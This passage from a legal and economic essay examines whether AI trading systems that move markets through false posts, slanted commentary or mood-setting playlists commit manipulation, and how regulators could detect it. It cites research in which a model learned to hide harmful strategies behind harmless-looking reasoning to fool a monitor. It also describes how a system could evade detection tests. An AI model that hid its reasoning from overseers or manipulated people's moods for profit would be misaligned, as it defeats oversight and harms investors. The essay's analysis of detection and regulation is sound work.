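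The fund could also ruin this evidence, even by accident. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model's reward depended partly on a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still pursuing harmful strategies. If the fund penalised its agent for mentioning the index, the agent might stop mentioning it in the logs without changing the playlists. The penalty could then be evidence against the staff who introduced it, since they must have had some reason to worry about what the agent wrote.

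### Treating AI as a risk instead

Courts could avoid all these tests by assuming that software has no intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, but that the people and companies who use them should not escape liability as a result. They suggest that the law could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold its designers and users to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would do. Where an offence requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the designers and users took reasonable care.

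Ayres and Balkin's main argument is about why the law considers states of mind. The US Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty mind before the state can punish someone for online threats, partly because cautious speakers might otherwise censor themselves. Software has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin conclude that it needs no such protection. They also conclude that nobody should owe a lower duty of care just because they replaced a person with a program.

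This is convincing for Case A, where a rule of reasonable care would hold the fund liable without any inquiry into the language model's intent. Ayres and Balkin point to a similar approach in a US Senate bill from December 2023, which would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities violations and made defendants liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

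The argument is weaker for ordinary trading. Software that buys shares for a pension fund will foreseeably push up their price. If the law presumed that the software intended this, only the other elements of the offence would protect the fund from a manipulation charge. The presumption might deter the fund, though it would not deter the software. A standard of reasonable care would cause less trouble, because it would let the court consider why the fund was buying. In Case C, however, reasonable care might require very little at first, since there is little evidence that a playlist can move an index.

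Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that people who deny AI intentions underestimate how flexible the law already is. Courts enforce contracts according to what people's words conveyed, whatever they privately meant, and convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the system. They are a little unfair to Ayres and Balkin, who also propose ascribing intentions to software. In practice, Gervais and Nay would look at how the system behaved, while Ayres and Balkin would mostly look at whether people had managed the risk.

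Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not act for reasons and that picking outputs at random from learned probabilities is not choice. If Keshet is right, a language model cannot deserve blame. But a court could still use a counterfactual test to learn why the playlists followed the fund's position, just as an engineer can find out why a machine failed without blaming it.

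### What would a finding of intent achieve?

Software is not a legal person and cannot pay a fine or go to prison. Its intention would not automatically make the fund guilty either. Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory, but Ashton explains that the other person must have committed one. Software cannot commit a crime, so its owner cannot be an accessory.

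The finding would be more useful as evidence of what people knew. If the fund's own test showed that the system chose songs for their effect on the index, staff who saw the result could no longer claim ignorance. Ashton suggests that an accepted definition of machine intent would make that excuse harder to use in general, especially for owners who avoided finding out.

Attributing intent to software could also help establish what happened. Some offences, such as spoofing, are partly defined by intent. If software can have no intentions, a system that discovers spoofing by itself never places a spoof order in the legal sense, unless a person behind it had the intent. The same problem affects efforts to make software obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to follow human laws. An agent that follows the ban on spoofing would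 need some definition of its own intent, or it could not tell which orders to avoid.

Legislators could go further and attribute a system's intention to the firm that uses it. This would add little in Case A, where a reckless fund is already liable. In Case C it could supply the purpose that nobody at the fund had, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade the court that a price moved by cheerful songs is artificial.

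## Do laws that look at effects instead of intent reach further?

Laws that look at effects reach further in Cases A and B because a regulator does not have to prove that anyone at the fund had a plan. They help much less in Case C. Most still require a misleading signal, an artificial price or a deception. The regulator must also show that the conduct affects prices, and the evidence about mood is weakest on that point.

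The comparisons below assume that the fund trades index futures in the country concerned, and that nobody there suspects what the system has learned.

### Europe's definition, clause by clause

The main European law is the Market Abuse Regulation (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014). National regulators enforce it with fines and other civil penalties. *Article 12 Market manipulation* defines manipulation in four general clauses and a list of examples, one of which fits Case B closely.

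| Clause | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 12(1)(a) | A trade, order or "any other behaviour" that gives a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or secures an abnormal or artificial price, or is likely to do either | None, but there is a defence for legitimate reasons |
| 12(1)(b) | A trade, order or other activity that affects a price, or is likely to, and uses a fictitious device or "any other form of deception or contrivance" | None stated |
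| 12(1)(c) | Spreading information that has, or is likely to have, either of the effects in 12(1)(a) | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
| 12(1)(d) | Supplying false inputs to a benchmark, or otherwise manipulating its calculation | Knew or ought to have known, for false inputs; otherwise none stated |
| 12(2)(d) | Giving an opinion about an asset in the media while holding a position in it, and profiting from the opinion's effect, without properly disclosing the conflict | None stated |

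Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. The UK text differs in details, such as which trading venues it covers and who can update the official list of warning signs, but it prohibits the same conduct and has the same state-of-mind requirements.

Clause (a) comes closest to a pure effects-based rule. In *Winterflood Securities v FSA* (2010), a firm accused of distorting a small company's share price said it had not meant to mislead anyone. The English Court of Appeal held, under an earlier version of the rule, that the regulator did not have to prove an intent to mislead. In a 2011 case about the trading firm IMC Securities, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a price need not stay artificial for any minimum time, so a distortion that fades within an hour can count.

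The defence in clause (a) would not help the fund much. The accused must show that they had legitimate reasons and that their conduct matched a practice the regulator has formally accepted. If software chose the songs, the fund may have no reasons to offer, and no regulator has accepted mood-setting playlists as a market practice.

The fund's better argument is that clause (a) does not apply to Case C. It could say, as in the US, that gloomy listeners really want to sell, so their sales are not a false signal. A fall of five basis points is not abnormal for an index that typically swings by 100 basis points in a day. Whether the fall is artificial depends on whether a playlist is a legitimate cause of a price, which US courts would also have to decide.

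Clause (b)'s wording is more promising, because a contrivance need not be a lie. The German version, which has equal legal force, refers to *Kunstgriffe*, or tricks. American courts have read a similar phrase in US law as requiring deception, but European courts are free to read theirs more broadly. Secretly matching songs to a futures position is arguably a trick even if every song is what it appears to be. But it is odd to say that a fund used a trick that nobody there knew about. A court might therefore read a purpose requirement back into clause (b), the clause that fits Case C best.

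A regulator might also try clause (d), since a share index is a benchmark. The regulation's preamble defines the calculation broadly, to include receiving and evaluating all the data behind it. But the songs would change share prices, and the index provider would then calculate the index correctly from those prices. If that counted as manipulating the calculation, so would anything else that moved a large company's share price.

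Under clauses (a) and (b), the regulator would at least have to show that the songs were likely to affect the market. It could avoid this problem by alleging attempted manipulation, which the regulation also bans, but it is hard to attempt something without intending it. Without evidence of intent, the regulator would have to prove an effect that researchers have struggled to detect.

Case A is much easier. The fund ought to know that a language model can invent facts, so clause (c) applies even if nobody read the posts. This "ought to know" test is closer to negligence than to the recklessness that US securities fraud law requires. A regulator might try to avoid the test by calling the posts "other behaviour" under clause (a). A court would probably reject that argument, because it would leave the knowledge requirement in clause (c) with no purpose.

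The example in Article 12(2)(d) directly addresses Case B. Suppose the fund is short, publishes commentary calling the market overpriced, and profits when the index falls. If the fund has not disclosed its position, this can be manipulation even if the opinion is sincere and every fact in the commentary is correct. In the United States, not disclosing the position would probably be lawful.

The fund could still avoid the provision by disclosing its position, publishing only facts, or publishing before it trades. Publishing first would work because the wording covers only people who have "previously taken positions". The other clauses could then apply only if something was misleading or artificial. The preamble treats deliberately omitting important facts as a form of false information, so a fund that reported only bad news might still be at risk.

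### Intent returns with criminal punishment

A separate EU directive deals with prison sentences. It requires EU countries to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally" (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Market manipulation*, 2014). It also omits the words "or is likely to", so the conduct must actually give a false signal or secure an artificial price. Countries may go further, but the directive does not require them to criminalise careless manipulation. Britain did not take part in the directive, and its criminal offences require intent, knowledge or recklessness.

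A fund that suspects nothing therefore mainly risks a civil penalty in Europe. EU countries must allow fines on companies of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for manipulation, and such a fine could exceed the $25 million a year that the fund might make from its songs.

The preamble also says that a company should not be held responsible if it took all reasonable measures to prevent market abuse and an employee committed it anyway. It does not mention abuse committed by software despite such measures. A careful fund would argue that its software should be treated the same way, but a regulator could reply that software is the fund's own tool.

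### Australia's artificial price

Section 1041A of Australia's Corporations Act bans taking part in a transaction that creates, or is likely to create, an artificial price. In *Director of Public Prosecutions (Cth) v JM* (2013), the High Court of Australia used the trader's purpose to decide whether the price was artificial, even though the section's wording appears to depend only on effects.

Prosecutors alleged that JM's family had borrowed money against shares in a company the court called X Ltd. If the share price fell too far, the lender could demand more security. On July 4, 2006, JM's daughter bought shares near the end of trading, and the price closed at 35 cents, just high enough to prevent such a demand. Prosecutors said preventing it was her main reason for buying. JM pleaded not guilty, and the High Court was deciding a question of law before the trial, not whether the allegations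 were true.

The High Court rejected a lower court's view that prices are artificial only when they result from practices such as cornering. It held that genuine supply and demand come from buyers who want to pay as little as possible and sellers who want to receive as much as possible. Someone who buys mainly to set the price is not such a buyer, so the resulting price is artificial. Prosecutors who prove that purpose do not also have to show what the price would otherwise have been.

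The judges said that purpose was only one way to prove the likely effect, not a separate element of the offence. They left open whether there were other ways to prove it. A prosecutor without evidence of purpose would have to show in another way that the price was artificial, and the judges gave little guidance on how to do that.

The High Court's definition favours the fund in Case C. Gloomy listeners who sell their shares still want the best price, so their sales are part of genuine supply. The fund's own sales are genuine too, because it wants to sell high and buy back low. Section 1041A also applies only to transactions, so it does not cover playing a song.

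Australia has a better rule for Case A. Section 1041H bans conduct in relation to a financial product that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive, regardless of intent. Breaking it is not a crime, but people who lose money can sue. The section would cover the false posts and any misleading commentary in Case B. It would not obviously cover the songs, which are not about a financial product.

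### India and the Jane Street case

India's regulations on unfair trading take almost the opposite approach to Europe's clause (a), because they relax the requirement of deceit but keep some of the wording about purpose. The law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates quotes the regulations' definition of fraud, which covers any act or omission done in order to induce someone to deal in securities, "whether in a deceitful manner or not". The regulations also define "dealing in securities" to include acts "knowingly designed to influence" investors' decisions.

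That could make India the riskiest place for the human manager who plays sad songs and admits wanting investors to sell. The manager has knowingly designed something to influence investors, and the lack of a lie may not be a defence. But the same wording protects the fund when nobody there knows what the software is doing. Regulation 4(2)(e) bans "any act or omission amounting to manipulation" of a price or benchmark. It mentions no state of mind, but it doesn't define manipulation.

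In Case A, the fund would be at risk because the definition of fraud also includes reckless and careless representations. In Case B, it could rely on an exception for general comments about the economy or market trends, but only if it made them in good faith. Good faith might be difficult to establish if the fund's position determined the tone of its comments.

The largest recent test of these regulations is the case against Jane Street, an American trading firm. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused it of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India reproduced SEBI's order in a circular, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

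According to SEBI, Jane Street bought large quantities of the bank shares and their futures in the morning, which pushed up the index. At the same time, it used options to make a much larger bet that the index would fall. Later in the day, it sold the shares and futures. On January 17, 2024, one of those days, SEBI found that trading in Bank Nifty options was 353 times the trading in the shares themselves. A firm could therefore move the smaller share market at modest cost and profit in the much larger options market. SEBI said that Jane Street did this on 15 days, and that on three others it traded heavily near the close to influence the final price. Over those 18 days, it made 44.7 billion rupees on the options and lost 2 billion on the shares and futures.

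The alleged scheme resembles the benchmark experiments, in which learning systems traded at a loss to move a price on which they had more at stake elsewhere. SEBI treated the losses as evidence of intent, reasoning that the morning purchases made little economic sense on their own. Although it wrote that Jane Street "and its trading systems were aware" that the effect on prices was artificial and temporary, SEBI did not rely on a theory of machine intent. It described the systems as designed to reverse the morning's trades, which implies that people had planned the strategy.

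SEBI's reasoning would be harder to apply to Case C, because the fund makes no losing trades, only an ordinary bet that the index will fall. A regulator would have to look for a sacrifice in the app instead, such as losing listeners by playing sad songs.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares had risen when the firm was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The firm also argues that SEBI and the exchange found no manipulation in earlier reviews, Kochuveedan reports in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). It deposited the alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees (about $503 million) and SEBI lifted its trading ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by early October 2026.

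The tribunal has not yet decided whether Jane Street broke the rules, so the allegations remain unproven. On October 21, 2026, more than 15 months after the order, it reserved its decision on whether SEBI must hand over more trading records, and SEBI said it was still investigating (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

### Does the EU AI Act cover sad songs?

The EU AI Act applies to harmful AI in general, so a regulator using it would not need to show that a price was artificial. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also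 cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Mood-setting content can be a covered technique even if, like the songs, it is audible and so not subliminal in the usual sense. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give background audio that changes people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious, as an example of manipulation. According to the guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending it. The guidelines are not binding, but they come closer to covering Case C than any of the market rules do.

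Harm is the main obstacle. The Act's preamble counts damage to financial interests as harm, but the losses in Case C would be tiny for most people. In the earlier estimate, 5 million traders in an audience of 100 million each had to sell an extra $1,200 of shares to lower the index by five basis points. A trader who sold $1,200 of shares at a price five basis points too low would lose 60 cents, which is too little to be significant harm to one person.

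The total is up to $3 million, and the Act refers to harm to a "group of persons" as well as to individuals, so a regulator could argue that many small losses add up to significant harm. That is reasonable, because a system that takes 60 cents from each of 5 million people is no better than one that takes $3 million from a single person. But if any large total were enough, the word "significant" would barely limit the ban for a popular app. A court might look instead for people with serious losses, such as a retiree who sold $100,000 of shares in a gloomy week and missed a 10% recovery.

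The regulator would also have to prove that the songs changed people's decisions to trade, or were likely to. The experiments on mood and risk-taking would mostly help the defence. Another difficulty is that the preamble says ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and advertisers have used music to influence customers since radio began.

The Act may be more useful in Case A, where the posts are deceptive and a false rumour about one bank could cost its shareholders a lot of money. But the fund could still argue that a language model's accidental errors are not "purposefully" deceptive. Accurate commentary in Case B seems unlikely to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision, especially if the fund discloses its position.

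The table shows how the three cases would probably come out if nobody at the fund knew what the system was doing.

| Law | Case A: false claims | Case B: accurate commentary | Case C: songs and feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK market abuse rules | Unlawful if the fund ought to have known | Unlawful if it gives opinions and hides its position | Probably lawful |
| EU criminal directive | No duty to criminalise without intent | No duty to criminalise without intent | No duty to criminalise without intent |
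| Australia | Unlawful under the misleading-conduct rule | Unlawful only if misleading | Probably lawful |
| India | Probably unlawful if careless | Doubtful; depends on good faith | Probably lawful unless someone designed it |
| EU AI Act | Possibly unlawful | Probably lawful | Possibly a covered technique, but harm is doubtful |

### What is manipulation without intent?

A legislature could extend these rules to Case C by dropping the requirement that something be misleading or artificial. It would then need another way to separate manipulation from ordinary conduct that moves prices, and scholars disagree about whether one exists.

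Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in 1991 that no objective definition of manipulation works, because a manipulator's purchase looks the same as anyone else's and only the trader's intent can distinguish it. They defined a manipulative trader as one who wants to move the price, does not expect it to move that way without the trade, and profits only from moving it, not from information. They doubted that banning such trades was worthwhile. They expected most schemes to fail because the manipulator's own sales would undo the price rise, and they thought a ban would make honest traders worry about how a regulator might interpret their orders.

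Case C weakens the point about failed schemes, because the fund relies on other people's trades to move the price. Fischel and Ross's doubt about telling good conduct from bad still applies, since a sad song sounds the same whether it is played for profit or for pleasure.

In 2008, Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan proposed defining illegal manipulation by its economic harm. A strategy would count only if it makes prices less accurate and markets less liquid, meaning that it costs other people more to trade. Requiring both harms protects useful trading, such as buying based on good research, which may make other traders more cautious but also makes the price more accurate.

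The songs in Case C would usually make prices less accurate. They might also reduce liquidity, because market makers who kept losing to the fund would protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices. But an effect of a few basis points on accuracy or liquidity would be hard to measure, and sad songs that corrected an overpriced index would not count as manipulation under this test. Kyle and Viswanathan's definition also requires that the trader intend to pursue the harmful scheme, so even this proposal is not purely effects-based.

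Merritt Fox, Lawrence Glosten and Gabriel Rauterberg (2018) sorted manipulation by how the manipulator makes money. Some manipulators spread false statements. Some buy and resell at a profit because the market reacts more strongly to their purchases than to their sales. Others trade to move a price on which they have a separate interest, as SEBI says Jane Street did. Fox and his co-authors disagree with Fischel and Ross's view that real trades should always be legal, and show that some of these schemes can be both profitable and harmful.

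Their approach is the most useful one for a learning system, because a regulator can examine how a strategy makes money without knowing what anyone was thinking. The fund's futures position is the separate interest. But the fund makes no trade that moves the price, so the approach would cover Case C only if the law treated songs and feeds like trades.

### Football teams, broadcasters and advertisers

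A law that treated any conduct that pushed prices away from the facts as manipulation could reach too far, because many people change investors' moods in their ordinary work. A national football team may lower its country's share index by losing. Broadcasters choose sad films, and advertisers pay for cheerful music.

European courts can avoid this result by reading "misleading" and "artificial" narrowly. But if a sad film is not a misleading signal about shares, neither is a sad song in the fund's app. A rule that looked only at effects could not distinguish them, because both affect their audience in the same way. The fund differs from the filmmaker because it bets on the mood it creates.

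Two provisions of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation depend on whether a person profits, and neither requires proof that the person meant to mislead anyone. Article 12(2)(d) applies only to people who hold a position and profit from the effect of their opinions. Article 21 requires regulators to take press freedom into account when they judge journalism, but withdraws that protection from people who profit from the information they spread.

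A legislature could extend the idea to all content by banning people from trading on their own influence. The simplest ban would forbid anyone to hold a position that gains from the effect of content they control. The goalkeeper and the broadcaster would comply as long as they did not bet on the market. But the ban would also cover activist short sellers and Hunterbrook, whose fund trades before its newsroom publishes. It could also cover a film studio whose pension fund owns shares, since a successful comedy might lift the market slightly.

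A narrower version would apply only if the position changed the content. The studio would be safe because it would have released the same comedy without the pension fund. A short seller who finds evidence of fraud, takes a position and then publishes would usually be safe too, because the evidence led to both the position and the report. The rule would cover the fund in Case C, because it would have played different songs if it had been long.

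A learning system could get around that version. Suppose it picks random days to play sad songs, and goes short shortly before each one. The position no longer affects the songs, because the days were chosen first, but the fund profits just as before. A better test would be whether the content would have been different if trading profits had not counted towards the system's reward. An app rewarded only for serving its listeners would have no reason to play them sad songs on random days.

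This test would also reach some people who don't use AI. In 2014 the economist Dong Lou found that companies tend to spend more on advertising before their executives sell shares, and less afterwards. Share prices tended to be higher when advertising increased, and later fell back. If executives timed the campaigns to get a better price for their own shares, they did something close to Case C, though more by attracting attention than by changing mood. Some people would see that as a reason to adopt the test, though companies would probably argue that it shows the test is too broad. Advertising has many purposes, so a court would have to decide how much the planned share sales had influenced the spending.

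A regulator applying the test would need to prove only that trading profits had shaped the songs, not that the songs had moved the index. The test would therefore work more like a conflict-of-interest rule than an effects-based one. Under Article 12(2)(d), a person with such a conflict can avoid liability by disclosing it. That makes sense for an opinion, which readers can discount once they know who profits from it. It may work less well for music, because a sad song would still be sad even if listeners were told that the app's owner is betting against the market.

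## Can manipulation through mood be detected by its effects?

A regulator probably couldn't detect manipulation through mood from prices alone. If a playlist moves a broad index by five basis points a day, the regulator would need about 50 years of market data to have a good chance of noticing. The regulator could find out within a few months whether a fund's content follows its trading positions, but would need the fund's publishing records as well as its trades. No regulator appears to compare the two routinely.

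### What a regulator would have to show

To prove that the fund in Case C moved the index through mood and gained from it, a regulator must show that the songs changed how listeners felt, that those feelings changed the price, and that the fund profited from the change.

The last step, calculating the fund's profit, is mostly arithmetic. The hardest step is showing that the songs moved the price. Until the regulator has done that, the profit is weak evidence of manipulation, because a fund that was simply good at predicting falls would make the same profit.

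Some charges, such as attempt, do not require the price to have moved. A court might also not care whether the songs worked through mood or in some other way. But a charge that depends on an artificial price needs evidence that the songs caused it.

### Event studies and sudden shocks

In US securities fraud cases, expert witnesses usually measure the effect of a statement on a share price with an event study. They first use ordinary days to estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

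expected return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's average return when the market is flat, and b measures how strongly it follows the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

and divide the result by its standard error, which reflects how much the abnormal return varies on ordinary days. A result beyond the usual two standard errors counts as significant.

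Suppose that in Case A the system posts that a healthy bank has run out of cash, and the bank's shares fall 9.2% that day while the market falls 1%. If a is zero and b is 1.2, the expected return is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −8%. If the abnormal return has a standard error of 2%, it is four standard errors below zero, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The method often misses smaller price changes. If the same post had lowered the shares by 2%, the test would have detected it only about 17% of the time. Economists designed event studies to average over many companies or events, according to *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, whereas a fraud case usually concerns one company and a few events. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, add that a study of one company cannot average away other news. If the bank had also reported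 poor earnings that morning, the test would not have shown how much of the fall came from the post, though some courts expect experts to work this out.

In turbulent markets, the test can also show an effect when there is only noise, because share prices make extreme moves more often than the usual statistical model assumes (EventStudyTools, *Correct Use of Event Studies in Securities Litigation*).

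These weaknesses have mattered more since *Halliburton II* (2014). Investors who sue together over a false statement can usually presume that they all relied on it, because they all traded at a price that reflected it. In *Halliburton II*, the Supreme Court let defendants defeat that presumption early in a case by showing that the statement did not affect the price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (2015) predicted that this would make event studies even more important. A defendant whose content had only a small effect on the price could easily produce a study that found no effect.

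An event study is also harder to use in Case C, because it subtracts the movement of the market, and the songs are supposed to move the market itself. Comparing one company's shares with the S&P 500 would subtract most of the effect. An expert could study the index instead, but there would be no broader market to compare it with, except perhaps foreign indices, so almost all of its daily swing would remain as noise.

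### Why it would take 50 years

A small push that happens every day might still show up in the average. The number of days needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the typical daily swing and δ is the effect. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, at 80%.

With a daily swing of 100 basis points and an effect of five basis points, a generous assumption given the measured effects of mood on broad indices, the test needs about 3,100 trading days, or more than 12 years. Even this assumes the expert already knows how the index would have moved on average without the songs, which in practice they would have to estimate from other days. Comparing equal numbers of days with and without the songs takes four times as many days in total, about 12,500, or 50 years.

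The earlier formula for how long a system needs to detect an effect, 16σ²/δ², gives only about half as many days because it is based on when the effect equals two standard errors. A test still misses an effect of that size about half the time.

The wait depends heavily on the size of the effect and the amount of noise. The figures in this table are rounded.

| What the expert measures | Typical swing (basis points) | Effect (basis points) | Simple test | Comparison with and without content |
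|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Index over a day | 100 | 5 | 3,100 days | 12,500 days |
| Index over a day | 100 | 10 | 800 days | 3,100 days |
| Index over a day | 100 | 50 | 31 days | 130 days |
| Index over ten minutes | 16 | 5 | 80 windows | 320 windows |
| Average of 100 unrelated shares over a day | 20 | 5 | 130 days | 500 days |
| Average of 100 slightly related shares over a day | 66 | 5 | 1,400 days | 5,500 days |

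Doubling the effect cuts the time needed to detect it to a quarter. False news can have an effect so large that a single instance is enough. The Dow fell by about 1% within minutes of a false post from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. An index that swings by 1% a day typically moves only about 0.11% in five minutes, so the fall was roughly nine times the normal movement.

Shorter windows help if the whole effect arrives quickly. With one burst of content a day, 320 ten-minute windows take about 15 months to collect. But if the songs push the index down by five basis points gradually over the whole day, each window captures only about an eighth of a basis point, and shorter windows don't help. A slow change of mood seems more likely to have this gradual effect.

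Studying many shares helps in Case B, where the commentary might mention some companies and not others. The last two rows assume that each share's abnormal return varies by 200 basis points a day. If the 100 shares' returns are uncorrelated after the expert removes the market's movement, their random swings mostly cancel out. A correlation of just 0.1 between them makes the wait about eleven times as long, because they then share some noise that averaging across the shares doesn't remove. In Case C, the expert would also struggle to find shares that the songs don't affect. They could compare small companies with large ones, since mood probably affects small ones more, but that would measure only the difference between the two effects.

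A regulator that tested a single year of data to save time would detect a five-basis-point effect about 7% of the time, and would overstate the effect whenever it detected one. With 125 days of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 12.6 basis points, so a measured gap would have to be at least about 25 basis points to be significant, five times the true effect. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, show that the same bias makes observed price effects in fraud cases systematically too large, and they propose ways to correct it. A court that based a fine or damages on the uncorrected figure would punish the fund for more harm than it did.

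Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, object that the 5% threshold comes from academic research and does not match the law's standards of proof. Most American civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. This is a good reason to accept a less strict threshold for a suspicious fall of 3% in one company's shares, but it would not be enough to prove Case C. A gap of exactly five basis points in a year of data would be only about 8% more likely if the songs had that effect than if they had none, so it would be very weak evidence of the effect.

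Even 50 years of data would not settle the question if the system chose its songs for a reason connected with the market. If it played sad songs whenever it predicted a fall, the index would tend to fall on those days whether or not anyone was listening. To rule this out, somebody would have to choose the songs at random.

### Can a system learn what a regulator cannot see?

A system that learns only from the index faces the same noise as the regulator. If an effect of five basis points can't be distinguished among swings of 100, the reward gives the system almost no information about the songs. Tsaknaki and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their trading strategy at realistic volatility.

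Q-learning has another limit: its estimates may never settle, however long it trains. Suppose the system gives each new result a weight of 1% (the α in the earlier formula) and ignores later rewards. Old results then fade from its estimates, which keep fluctuating by about seven basis points around the true value. The difference between its estimates for two playlists fluctuates by about ten basis points, so the system would keep switching between them even if the effect were five basis points.

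This symmetry is only partial, though it is reassuring that the effects regulators are least able to detect are also the ones a simple system is least likely to exploit deliberately. A regulator needs proof, while a fund needs only a bet that is better than even. If a system plays upbeat songs on a random half of the days for a year, keeps all its results, and then picks the playlist with the higher average, it will pick the right one 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time, it will settle on songs that move the index against its position. The regulator's test, using the same data, would find the effect 7% of the time. If changing the playlist costs nothing, it is sensible for the fund to act on such weak evidence.

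The system also has exact data on when it changed the songs, which an outsider may lack. If it varies them at random during training, it runs a controlled experiment that nobody else can see. Randomising makes it possible to distinguish causing a fall in the index from predicting one, though it does not make the index less noisy.

The system would gain a much larger advantage from seeing what individual users do. Suppose the fund's content appears in a brokerage app, which also records its customers' trades. The system could play upbeat songs to a random half of them. If their daily net buying has a standard deviation of $5,000 and the songs raise the average by $100, the system needs about 39,000 traders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An app with a million users, of whom 5% trade on a given day, would supply enough traders in two days, whereas 50 years of index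 prices were not enough to detect an effect. The test can be this short because news affects both groups equally and so drops out of the comparison.

That experiment would show only that the songs change trading, but the system could infer their effect on prices from what economists already know about how buying moves prices. A system rewarded only for the fund's profit might never use the customer data, though a planning system that received the data as an input could.

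Training in a simulator also avoids the noise of the real market, and would leave no sign of the learning in market prices.

The most worrying systems are therefore the ones with private data. A regulator that looks only at prices would miss them, so it would do better to obtain the same data from the firm.

### Other ways to find out

Four methods could help, and each requires different data.

| Method | Data needed | What it could show in Case C |
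|---|---|---|
| Price surveillance | Market prices and orders | That the index moved unusually |
| Matching records | The fund's positions and a log of what the app played | That the songs and the positions go together |
| Randomised holdout | A random group of users who get ordinary songs, with data on their mood or trades | That the songs change mood or trading |
| Ablation test | A copy of the system and a simulated market | That the system relies on the songs for its profit |

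Price surveillance is useful in Case A, where a false post and a sudden fall come minutes apart, but it produces too many false alarms when the effects are small. A 390-minute trading day contains 39 ten-minute windows, so a year of 250 trading days contains 9,750. A detector that flagged the most extreme 5% would raise almost 490 alarms a year on a single index, even if nobody were manipulating it. In court, a flagged movement would only be a reason to look for its cause.

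Matching records is far quicker, because the regulator doesn't have to find a small effect in a noisy price. If the songs match the fund's position on 70% of days, as in the earlier example, about 47 days of records give the test 80% power. The regulator should check both whether the songs follow the positions and whether the positions follow the songs, since a fund could choose its sad days at random and then trade to fit them.

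News can produce the same pattern. On a day of alarming headlines, listeners may choose sad songs while the fund goes short. A regulator could allow for this by checking whether the music on rival apps was also sadder that day. It should also avoid treating each matching day as independent evidence. If the fund holds one position for a month and the playlist changes with the seasons, 20 matching days amount to little more than one observation.

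A regulator that screened 10,000 pairs of funds and apps at the 5% level would get about 500 false matches. With a threshold of four standard errors, it would expect fewer than one, provided the days were independent. But it would first need to know which funds influence which apps, and a fund that pays for content through an intermediary might not appear in the ownership records.

A strong match between the position and the songs would be good evidence that one affected the other, but it would not show that either affected the index. The match might be enough under a conflict-of-interest rule, and it could support an inference of purpose if staff had seen the pattern, but it would not prove an artificial price.

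A randomised holdout would be the best evidence of how the songs affect listeners. The firm would give a random 10% of users songs chosen by software with no access to the fund's position, then compare them with everyone else. Because the groups are random, a reliable difference between them must come from the songs. Judges deciding whether to admit an expert's method consider its error rate, which the expert can calculate in advance here. False alarms come mainly from testing many outcomes, so the expert should name the primary outcome before looking at the data.

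However, both groups of users trade at the same index price, so comparing them cannot show that the price moved. An expert could only estimate the effect on the price. Suppose the holdout shows that the songs make each trader sell an extra $100, and 5 million traders hear them. The extra selling would total $500 million. In the earlier model of a $60 trillion market, that would lower the index by about 0.4 basis points if each dollar of selling lowers the market's value by $5, or by about two basis points if each dollar lowers it by $25. The defence would dispute the choice between those multipliers, with good reason.

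The firm could instead withhold the songs from everyone on random days. This would test the effect on the price directly, but it would again take 50 years.

An ablation test uses a sandbox, a closed simulation where the system's orders and songs reach nobody. Experts run a copy of the system normally, then run it again with its control over the songs cut off, and see how much profit it loses. They can replay the same simulated morning both times, so the random swings that make tests in the real market so slow mostly cancel out.

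The result depends on how the programmer made the simulated investors react to music, though. If they respond to it, the test may wrongly flag a system whose songs don't affect real people. If they ignore it, the test will miss any effect on real investors. The system may also perform badly without its songs only because it has never traded without them, so the experts should train a second copy that never had them. And if the system can use either songs or the order of a feed, it may switch to one when the experts cut off the other and perform almost as well, so they would have to cut off both.

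One version of the test does not require realistic investors. Experts give the copy the same morning's data twice, once with a long position and once with a short one, and compare the playlists. If the songs differ, the position caused the change, because nothing else was different. A court could rely on that as evidence of how the software behaves, so long as the copy matched the system the fund was using at the time. The test would not show whether the songs moved the real index.

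Manipulators may also change their methods once they know what a detector looks for.

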